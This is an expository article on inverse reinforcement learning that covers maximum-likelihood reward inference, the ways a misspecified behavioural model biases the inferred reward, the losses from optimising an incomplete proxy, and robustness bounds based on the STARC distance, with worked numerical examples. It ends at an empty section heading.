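# Reward misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, and distributionally robust alternatives to maximum-likelihood estimation

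## Inferring a reward from demonstrations by maximum likelihood

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, which can be a person, an animal or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead searches for a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. By then, economists had been estimating closely related models, called dynamic discrete choice models, for over a decade. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

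The usual method, maximum likelihood, is to assume a rule that connects rewards to behaviour and then pick the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Any fault in that rule carries over to the estimate. If the demonstrator acts on aims, information or options missing from the data, the estimate can be wrong however many demonstrations are recorded. Distributionally robust methods replace the single assumed probability distribution with a set of distributions and optimise for the worst case in the set.

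### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the basic IRL problem, the analyst knows all of this except r. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. The state would hold the positions and speeds of nearby cars, the actions are braking and accelerating, and the unknown reward is the driver's trade-off between speed and safety.

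A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of one trajectory is r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …, and the value J(π) of a policy is its expected return. It helps to summarise a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times it can expect to take action a in state s:

η(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

J(π) is then the sum of η(s,a)·r(s,a) over all states and actions. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this splits evaluation into a step that does not involve the reward and a step that is linear in it. (Some authors multiply η by 1 − γ so that it sums to one.)

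Most of the basic theory assumes the reward is linear in the features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ is a list of features the analyst has chosen, such as closing speed and distance to the car behind, and w is the list of weights to estimate. The policy's expected discounted feature counts, μ(π), are the sum of η(s,a)·φ(s,a) over all states and actions, so J(π) = w·μ(π).

### From a reward to behaviour

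Inferring a reward from observed actions requires an assumption, called the behavioural model, about how the actions depend on the reward. Most IRL algorithms use one of three such models, according to Skalse and Abate. Let Q⋆(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

- Optimality: the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q⋆.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ⋆(s,a)), so better actions are more likely but every action is possible. A larger β means fewer mistakes.
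- Maximum causal entropy: the demonstrator maximises expected return plus α times the entropy of its choices, where the entropy −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is largest when all actions are equally likely.

A likelihood that assumes strict optimality gives every mistake probability zero, so a single mistake in the demonstrations rules out the true reward. The two noisy models avoid this problem but differ in how they value actions. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that every later choice will be perfect, whereas the causal-entropy model accounts for randomness in later choices. Skalse and Abate compare two train routes, one direct and one slightly quicker if no connection goes wrong. The entropy term roughly captures the appeal of the direct train to someone who knows they may make a mistake.

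Maximum causal entropy is the model that Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular formulation of IRL. With α = 1 its policy comes from the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

In the soft Bellman equations, V(s) is a log-sum-exp over actions instead of the maximum used in the ordinary equations. One can solve them by guessing Q, substituting the guess into the right-hand sides to get a new Q, and repeating. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that this works. Changing the entries of Q by at most δ changes V by at most δ, and discounting shrinks that to γδ. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, and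 only one Q can satisfy the equations. Only the ratio r/α affects the policy, so setting α = 1 just fixes the unit, and the estimated reward is in units of the demonstrator's noise.

Economists derive the same policy from a model in which the demonstrator never randomises. Each action carries, besides r(s,a), a private shock that the demonstrator sees and the analyst does not, and the demonstrator takes the action with the highest total. Kang shows that if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the resulting choice probabilities are exactly the soft policy above, and no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts. The standard model therefore allows for some things the analyst cannot see, but only under assumptions that Rawat and Rust call restrictive: the shocks must follow that one distribution, and they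 must not persist from one period to the next. A driver's being late for work, for example, would violate the second assumption, because the lateness persists from one junction to the next.

The smallest case has one choice between options A and B and no future. The log-odds then equal the difference in reward:

log(π(B)/π(A)) = r(B) − r(A)

If a demonstrator chooses B 75% of the time, the odds of choosing B are 3 to 1, so the estimated difference in reward is ln 3, about 1.10. The choices don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, because rewards of 0 and 1.10 predict the same choices as rewards of 5 and 6.10.

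### The likelihood and the fitting loop

For a record of many trajectories, the log-likelihood of w is the sum of log π(a|s) over every recorded step, where π is the soft policy for the reward w·φ. (The transition probabilities also enter the likelihood, but they do not depend on w.) Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), Gleave and Toyer can add these terms up along a trajectory, and nearly everything cancels. Up to a constant, the average log-likelihood is

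L(w) = w·μ(D) − V(s₀)

μ(D) is the demonstrator's feature counts, the sum of γᵗφ(sₜ,aₜ) along each recorded trajectory, averaged over trajectories. A reward scores well if the demonstrator's return under it is high relative to the soft value at the start. Raising all rewards together doesn't improve the score, because both terms rise.

The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the policy, so the derivative of V(s₀) unrolls, step after step, into the features the model's policy expects to collect. That leaves a gradient with a plain meaning, the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's:

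∇L(w) = μ(D) − μ(π)

Gleave and Toyer note that L is a true likelihood only at γ = 1, because with γ below 1 the formula raises the probability of each action to the power γᵗ. They also note that the cancellation assumes transitions in the data occur at exactly the rates in P, which is only approximately true of a finite dataset.

The fitting loop follows directly.

1. Compute μ(D) from the demonstrations, once.
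2. Start from some w, for instance all zeros.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the reward w·φ and read off the policy π.
4. Run π forward from the starting distribution to get its occupancy measure, and from that μ(π).
5. Replace w by w plus a step size times μ(D) − μ(π).
6. Return to step 3 until the two sets of counts agree closely enough.

In the one-choice case, let the single feature be 1 for B and 0 for A, and let the step size be 1. At w = 0 the model chooses B 50% of the time and the demonstrator chooses it 75% of the time, so w rises by the gap, 0.25. The model then chooses B 56% of the time, the gap is 0.19, and w rises to 0.44. The steps get smaller and w settles at 1.10.

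When the fit converges, the model's policy matches the demonstrator's feature counts. If the true reward is linear in φ, the policy also earns the same true return as the demonstrator, even if several values of w produce that policy. If φ omits something the demonstrator cares about, this guarantee no longer holds and the estimated weights can be biased. The fit also gives the best worst-case prediction against an adversary who may choose any behaviour consistent with the feature counts.

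Step 3 takes the most computation, because every trial value of w requires solving a whole decision problem. In John Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, the classical version in econometrics, an outer loop climbs the likelihood and an inner loop solves for Q at each trial w. The number of operations the usual inner solver needs grows with the cube of the number of states. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, avoid solving the inner problem fully by alternating one improvement of the policy with one small step on the reward. They also estimate the transition rule from data and penalise actions about which that estimate is uncertain. For a linear reward, they prove that any point where the gradient of their objective vanishes is a global optimum. For a neural-network reward, they prove only that the algorithm reaches an approximate stationary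 point.

### Why the reward and not only the policy

Someone who only wants to copy the demonstrator can skip inferring a reward and fit π(a|s) directly. One reason to infer a reward is to use it in a new environment. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the goals behind it stay the same. Rawat and Rust give the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which had been high for so long that past data contained little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. On a larger scale, a Google Maps project fitted a route reward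 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, with a reported 16–24% improvement in routes by the project's own global measure.

The other reason to infer a reward is to learn what someone wants, for its own sake. Skalse and Abate distinguish this from imitation, where the inferred preferences need not be real as long as they help reproduce the behaviour.

Transfer to a new environment requires a more accurate reward estimate than imitation does. For imitation, the reward only has to produce the right actions under the old transition rule, and many wrong rewards do. Rawat and Rust give the extreme example of r(s,a) = log π(a|s). This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly but contains only the policy, so in a new environment it is no more useful than a copy of the policy.

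### Three sources of error

Too little data is a familiar source of error. In the one-step case, the estimate of 1.10 has a standard error of about 0.23 with 100 independent choices and 0.023 with 10,000. Sequential problems add further error if the transition rule must also be estimated from data. Zeng and colleagues bound the resulting error in the likelihood by a constant times γ/(1 − γ) times the average transition error in the states the demonstrator visits. At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, and halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many samples. In their simulated running task, better coverage of the expert's states raised the learned policy's score from 7,641 with transition data of middling quality to 11,231 with the data that covered those states best. The expert scored 12,175. These scores measure the learned reward only indirectly, through the policy.

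Partial identifiability is a different problem, in which several rewards explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. The standard example is potential shaping. Pick any function h of the state and define

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

Each h(s′) added when the demonstrator enters a state is subtracted when the demonstrator leaves it, so the expected total reward changes only by −h(s₀), regardless of the demonstrator's actions. The policy and the likelihood therefore stay the same.

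Suppose a courier at a junction can take a bridge road or a tunnel road, each with its own exit to the depot. The true reward is 1 for choosing the tunnel and 0 for everything else. A shaped version gives 2 for choosing the bridge road, subtracts 2 at the bridge exit, and gives 1 for choosing the tunnel. With no discounting, both rewards total 0 for the bridge and 1 for the tunnel, and under both the courier takes the tunnel 73% of the time. If a diversion then sends traffic from the bridge road to the tunnel exit, the true totals stay the same. But the shaped reward no longer subtracts 2, so the bridge road totals 2 and the predicted share for the tunnel drops to 27%.

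Gleave and Toyer write that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy, while Rawat and Rust write that it does under new transitions. Both are right, because they define the reward differently. If the reward may depend on the next state s′, the shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) cancels under any transition rule. If the reward depends only on s and a, the shaping term is averaged over the old transition probabilities, so it no longer cancels under a new rule. Letting the reward depend on s′ still does not ensure transfer, because behaviour reveals only an action's average reward under the old transitions, not how that reward divides among the possible next states. Skalse and Abate conclude that, for the standard models, the ambiguity in the reward is harmless in the original environment, but nothing guarantees transfer to another.

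Analysts usually narrow the ambiguity by assumption. They can fix a reward in advance; for example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes an outside option with an immediate reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that making such an assumption for one action in every state is "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but its predictions for new conditions can fail. A short feature list also narrows the ambiguity, because most shaped rewards can then no longer be written as w·φ, but the same may be true of the true reward. Better evidence can help too. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same demonstrator in two environments with sufficiently different transitions identifies the reward up to a constant.

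Misspecification means that the process that generated the data is not among those the estimator considers. In the example where the demonstrator chose B 75% of the time, suppose that option A was unavailable on half the occasions, that the record does not show this, and that the demonstrator chose evenly between A and B whenever both were available. B's share is then 50% + 25% = 75%, and the estimated difference in reward is still 1.10, although the true difference is zero. Of the three errors, only sampling error shrinks as the record grows, and here that does harm because it makes the wrong estimate look more certain. The estimate is nearly five standard errors from the truth at 100 choices and nearly fifty at 10,000, and the fitted model reproduces the observed 75% exactly in both cases.

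## How an unrecorded part of the objective biases the estimate

When the data omit something the demonstrator acts on, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward still converges to a definite value, which one can calculate in advance in simple cases. Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982 worked out this value for misspecified models in general. It usually differs from the true reward, sometimes in sign.

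### The value the estimate converges to

Let g be the distribution that produces the data and f_w the distribution the model predicts with weights w. With many independent observations, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under g. The lecture notes in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) split that expectation into two parts:

E[log f_w] = E[log g] − KL(g‖f_w)

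The first term on the right does not depend on w. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(g/f_w) over data drawn from g, which is zero if g and f_w are identical and positive otherwise. With enough data, the weights that maximise the likelihood are therefore the ones that minimise the KL divergence. If some f_w equals g, the estimate converges to that w. Otherwise it converges to the pseudo-true value, the w whose predictions are closest to g by this measure. White gave the technical conditions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica 50(1), 1982).

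Despite its name, the pseudo-true value is not guaranteed by the theorem to be close to the quantity the analyst wants. KL divergence measures the difference between predictions about the recorded data, and two very different rewards can lead to almost the same predictions.

More data only narrow the estimate's spread around the pseudo-true value, with a standard error that falls as 1/√n. The usual formula for that standard error assumes a correct model, so analysts who doubt the model often use the "sandwich" formula, which estimates the spread from the data and stays valid when the model is wrong. But as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, the sandwich formula corrects only the variance around the pseudo-true value, which may not be the value the analyst wanted to estimate.

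Bayesian methods have the same problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that a posterior concentrates near the points that minimise the same KL divergence. The posterior's width can be wrong too. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a nominal 95% credible set under a misspecified model can contain its target far more or far less than 95% of the time.

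### A weight with the wrong sign

Suppose a commuter chooses each day between two routes. Let x be +1 if the first route is faster and −1 if it is slower, and let h be +1 if it is more comfortable and −1 if it is less comfortable. The true log-odds of taking the first route are x + 2h, so the commuter cares twice as much about comfort as about speed. The analyst records speed but not comfort.

On this network the faster route is usually the less comfortable one, with h = −x on 80% of days and h = x on the other 20%. On the first kind of day the log-odds of taking the faster route are 1 − 2 = −1, and the commuter takes it 27% of the time. On the second kind they are 1 + 2 = 3, and the commuter takes it 95% of the time. Writing σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns log-odds into a probability, the overall share is

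0.8·σ(−1) + 0.2·σ(3) = 0.406

The commuter takes the faster route less than half the time, so a model with speed as its only feature gives speed a weight of ln(0.406/0.594) = −0.38, although the true weight is +1. After 10,000 days the standard error is 0.02, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.42 to −0.34.

The sandwich formula gives the same standard error here because the fitted model has no fault detectable in the recorded data. It reproduces the frequency of each choice at each value of x, so its KL divergence from the recorded distribution is zero. But the estimate of −0.38 includes the effect of the discomfort that usually comes with speed, so it is a mistake to read it as the value the commuter places on speed alone.

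The mistake does no harm as long as the network stays the same. On an average day, the faster route is worth 1 + 2·(0.2 − 0.8) = −0.2 relative to the slower one, so a route planner that has data only on speed should choose the slower route. If the operator refurbishes the network so that both routes are equally comfortable, the faster route becomes worth 1 more than the slower one. A planner that optimises the fitted reward still picks the slower route and loses 1 every day. Tossing a coin would lose 0.5 a day on average, and choosing each route as often as it appears in the records would lose 0.59. The commuter, choosing without the planner, would take the faster route 73% of the time.

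Statisticians call this confounding. In records of past decisions, if a missing variable influenced both the action and its result, the association in the data no longer gives the effect of the action (*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, 2026). In models of consumer choice, the standard case is price, and *Bundle Choice Model with Endogenous Regressors* (2024) traces the problem to product characteristics that the data omit. If a well-made car costs more and also attracts more buyers, and the data do not record how well it is made, buyers will seem to mind high prices less than they do. Real data on car demand fit this account. In *Testing for Endogeneity* (2026), the estimated effect of price on demand was larger in models that allowed for a link between price and unrecorded characteristics, and a formal comparison favoured those models.

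The direction of the error depends on how the hidden factor varies with the recorded one. If comfort had coincided with speed on 80% of days, the fitted weight would have been 1.49, which is too high. The weight's sign flips only if comfort opposes speed on more than about 66% of days. An analyst who has never measured comfort doesn't know which case applies. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026), which estimates how friends influence smoking, describes the same problem in its own results. A taste for risk might raise both drinking and smoking, so omitting it would tend to inflate the coefficient on alcohol, but the omission also shrinks every coefficient, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

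### A hidden factor unrelated to the recorded features

When the hidden factor is independent of the recorded features, that shrinkage is the only bias. If comfort favours each route half the time regardless of speed, the commuter takes the faster route 0.5·σ(3) + 0.5·σ(−1) = 61% of the time, and the fitted weight is 0.45, which has the right sign but is too small.

*Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) derives the effect by treating omitted variables as additional noise. The standard model fixes the size of the demonstrator's noise, so extra noise shrinks the estimated weights. The model's own noise has variance π²/3, about 3.3, and comfort adds a variance of 4, so the estimated weights should be about √(3.3/7.3) = 0.67 times their true values. This approximation works best when the hidden factor has a bell-shaped distribution. With a comfort variable that takes only two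 values, the actual factor is 0.45 for a speed weight of 1, 0.43 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.53 for a weight of 2.

Shrinking every weight by the same factor is equivalent to assuming a noisier demonstrator, or a lower β in the Boltzmann model. The value of each policy, w·μ(π), shrinks by that factor too, so the ranking of policies does not change. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) supports the idea of a roughly common factor in a related model. It simulated people choosing whom to form ties with in a network, then left out a variable independent of everything else. The coefficients on the network features fell by about a fifth in each of 107 runs, all by roughly the same proportion. The corresponding effects on choice probabilities fell less uniformly, by 30% for one feature and 22% for another.

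This reassurance has two limits. First, independence may not last through a sequence of decisions. Suppose how much commuters care about comfort varies independently of where they start. After the first junction, the comfortable road will carry a disproportionate share of those who care more about comfort, so at the second junction this unrecorded preference is correlated with the recorded location. Second, the preserved ranking covers only the recorded features. The planner still ignores comfort and will trade it for speed if it can.

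### Information, plans and habits

Comfort was a term missing from the reward. A demonstrator may also act on information that the analyst lacks, follow a long-term plan that the record shows only in part, or choose from fewer options than the analyst assumes. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) collects cases of all of these.

The estimate can be biased when the analyst misjudges what the demonstrator knows. A sensible plan can look irrational if the demonstrator knows more than the analyst supposes, and a failed attempt can look like a preference if the demonstrator knows less. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an IRL algorithm that assumes full knowledge assigns reward to the walk itself. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill,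 or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different reward.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the expert observed from hidden noise that the expert did not. A radio warning that makes a driver brake is the first kind, and the driver's response to it is part of what the driver wants. A crosswind that disturbs both the recorded position and the recorded steering is the second kind, and it only distorts the evidence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a one-step example of unobserved confounding in which the expert and the imitator do not base their choices on the same variables. For every positive α, the expert earns a reward of α and the policy that IRL produces earns 0.5α.

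Long-term plans are a problem because the likelihood hardly depends on them. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a minor error in its account of the plan may bring it below 99%, and then the wrong model fits the data better. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the wrong model predicts that the person will ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that the details of someone's work usually show what the work is for, so the correct model should predict those details better. But they note that language models of the time that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than those built on it.

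The available records make plans even harder to recover. Online services hold short records of many people, and even their long records of individual users omit most of what happens offline. For example, the data include a student's visits to the course notes but probably not the exam or the job that followed.

Sometimes the behavioural model omits a bias in how people make decisions. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and finishes it on the last. A rational agent would do the work on day one or never, because waiting only makes the result worth slightly less. After six days of delay, an IRL model that assumes noisy rationality assigns very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. A model that includes hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight, never leads to that conclusion. Skalse and Abate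 cite broader evidence from Chan and colleagues, who tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, which shrank as the models improved.

Better prediction of a person's behaviour does not always correct the estimate of what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. A reward that gives smoking a positive value predicts Bob's behaviour in almost any circumstances, but it may still be wrong about what he values, and an assistant that relied on it would offer him cigarettes.

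### Options the demonstrator did not have

An analyst who believes that someone could have taken an action but declined will treat the refusal as evidence about that person's reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the person never had that option. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

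The error comes from the denominator of the likelihood. The Boltzmann model, applied here to whole demonstrations, divides by a sum over every demonstration in the choice set. Adding or removing alternatives changes that sum, and therefore which rewards make the observed choice probable.

Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated 20 × 20 grids, where a robot moves towards a goal square through areas with more or less lava. The unknown parts of the reward were the weight on lava and a constant amount for each time step. For each type of error, they generated six pairs of choice sets per grid, each with one real set and one assumed set. A simulated human gave the best demonstration in the real set, and the robot updated its beliefs using the assumed set. They measured regret, which they define as the true return of the policy the robot would have learned with the real set minus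 the true return of the policy it did learn. Regret can be negative here because a wrong assumption sometimes helps by luck.

| Assumed options, compared with the real ones | Was the best option really available? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some added | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Some added | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
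| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes about the choice set did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

When the best option was really available, the errors were harmless on average, and Freedman and colleagues prove this for the first two rows. Their proof assumes that the human would give the same demonstration from either set, and that mistaking set X for set Y is as likely as mistaking Y for X. Swapping the two sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is exactly zero. A single error can still do harm, however, and real errors need not be symmetric, since analysts may well overlook people's limitations more often than they invent them.

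Severe errors arise when the demonstration is the worst option in the set the robot assumes the human chose from. In one example, the human can choose only between two poor routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes the human had other options, all of them shorter and with less lava. It therefore infers that the human wants a long trip through as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of what the human wants.

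Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a large assumed set is more likely to contain something worse than what the human chose. This advice works better for their randomly generated sets than for some realistic errors. In a fifth grid, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot's only mistake was to assume one option too many, and the regret was 0.67. The peanut example and the earlier case of the unavailable option A have the same form.

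### Why optimising is worse than predicting

An incomplete reward can predict well as long as the omitted factors keep their usual relation to the recorded ones, but optimising that reward can change the relation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting loss of true utility has no limit, even if the omission is the reward's only error.

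In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources mean that beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A robot receives a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one, and it improves the proxy step by step towards its highest possible value. Two conditions together guarantee that true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

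- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If it has a floor, things must already be bad enough before it gets there.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among feasible states with utility of at least u. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. The robot can then lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute included in the proxy. This raises the proxy value, so the proxy's maximum must be at a state with utility below u.

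A small example that meets the conditions has utility −e^(−speed) − e^(−comfort), where speed and comfort add up to at most zero. At speed −1 and comfort 1, utility is −3.1. A planner that maximises only speed at first raises utility, which reaches −2 when both are zero, so omitting comfort initially looks harmless. Utility then falls back to −3.1 at speed 1 and comfort −1, and to −20.1 at speed 3 and comfort −3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same rise and fall in a model of content recommendation, where the designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the proxy included, optimising it eventually reduced total utility.

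The result comes from diminishing returns, since each further unit of speed adds less utility while each further unit of lost comfort subtracts more. If both the utility and the resource limit are linear, the compactness condition fails and a loss is no longer guaranteed in general. IRL usually assumes a linear reward, but that assumption offers little protection because the features may be nonlinear functions of the underlying attributes and the limits on what is feasible are rarely linear. Lower limits on the attributes matter more in practice. A train can only get so uncomfortable, which caps the loss from ignoring comfort, though perhaps at a level no passenger would accept.

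Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the robot holds the omitted attributes at their initial values, because it can then use a proxy that equals true utility in every state it visits. But the robot would have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. They also consider a person who regularly replaces the proxy with one built on whichever attributes currently matter most. This brings steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those the previous proxy left out.

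## How large the error in the inferred reward can be

The inferred speed weight in the commuter example was −0.38 instead of +1, an error that is easy to see because the reward has only one weight. A reward is generally a long list of numbers, many of which don't affect behaviour. Between 2022 and 2026, three groups of researchers tried to bound the error in the inferred reward that a wrong behavioural model can cause. Their results range from no guarantee to a bound proportional to the error in the behavioural model. The results differ mostly because the groups measure distance between rewards differently and allow different sets of rewards.

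### Measuring the distance between two rewards

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that Euclidean distance, the obvious measure of the error, can overstate or understate how differently two rewards rank policies. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists of reward values. Multiplying a reward R by 1,000 moves it a long way but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R are very close, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

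Skalse and Abate therefore use the STARC distance, which Skalse and other colleagues introduced in 2023. Computing it for a given transition rule and discount factor takes three steps.

1. Remove whatever cannot affect the ranking. Two changes to a reward have no effect on it: potential shaping, and moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing the average. Of all the rewards that differ from R only in these ways, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
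2. Normalise by dividing that reward by its length. (A reward that is indifferent between all policies has length zero at this point and stays at zero.)
3. Compare the two results by taking the Euclidean distance between them and halving it.

The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite orders. By Skalse and Abate's formula, it is the sine of half the angle between the normalised rewards, so orthogonal rewards have a distance of 0.71. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, rewards, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

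Suppose the commuter's conditions each day are independent of everything that happened before. The first step then leaves only the difference in reward between the two routes on each of the four kinds of day. When the first route is faster and more comfortable, faster only, more comfortable only, or neither, the true differences are 3, −1, 1 and −3, and the fitted differences are −0.38, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.38. After normalising, the two lists are 0.85 apart. A speed-only reward with the right sign would be 0.53 from the true reward, whatever its weight. The calculation counts each kind of day equally, however rare it is.

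The main argument for this distance is that it bounds the loss in true value from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. As a share of the gap in true value between the best and worst policies, that loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For any two rewards, some such switch also loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, but only under the transition rule and discount factor used to calculate it.

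### What a behavioural model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator actually follows another function, g. With unlimited data the analyst sees the policy g(R⋆), where R⋆ is the true reward, and infers some reward that would produce the same policy under f. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all rewards in the class under consideration:

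- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. This is the central condition, because it keeps the inferred reward close to the true one.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the analyst would also succeed if the model were right.
- Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too. The analyst then never meets behaviour that the model rules out.
- f and g are not the same function.

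For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when g amounts to shifting each reward by at most ε and then applying f. So the model is robust to demonstrators who behave exactly as it predicts for a reward close to their real one. This characterization is complete but hard to apply, because it doesn't show which human failings take that form.

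A wrong temperature does take that form, with ε equal to zero. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward, so a wrong β changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking. The same is true of the weight α in the causal-entropy model. This holds only if the temperature is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Someone who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening will appear to care less about whatever they decide in the evening.

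Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong temperature if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. If the inferred reward need only have the right optimal policies, the model tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability. For example, someone who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random would cause no error by this standard. The model that assumes strict optimality tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

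### Small changes in behaviour

An analyst never sees a demonstrator's exact policy, because the frequencies in a finite record differ a little from the underlying probabilities. One would hope that a slightly wrong policy leads to a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds exactly when rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than some fixed δ apart. They then prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. (A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, as in both the Boltzmann and the causal-entropy models.)

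The reason is the pair of tiny, opposite rewards from the start of the section. The inferred difference in reward is 0.004 for a demonstrator who chooses B 50.1% of the time and −0.004 for one who chooses it 49.9% of the time. The two policies are almost identical, but the inferred rewards are at the maximum STARC distance of 1.

Skalse and Abate accept that rewards so close to zero are unlikely, but point out that requiring every reward to have the same Euclidean length does not avoid the problem if the class contains every reward of that length. Nearly all of a reward's length can come from shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, with only a very small part reflecting real preferences. Reversing that part hardly changes the policy but reverses the ranking.

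A minimum strength of preference avoids this problem. If every reward in the class has a length between two fixed positive numbers after the first STARC step, then for every ε some δ works for the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, because a continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse. In the one-choice case, if the analyst knows that the demonstrator takes one option at least 60% of the time, the analyst can still identify that option when the observed share is off by five percentage points.

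The theorem therefore applies to demonstrators who are nearly indifferent, and confusing 0.004 with −0.004 harms them very little. The same mistake would matter more if their choices were noisy for another reason, such as not understanding what was at stake.

### A wrong discount factor or transition rule

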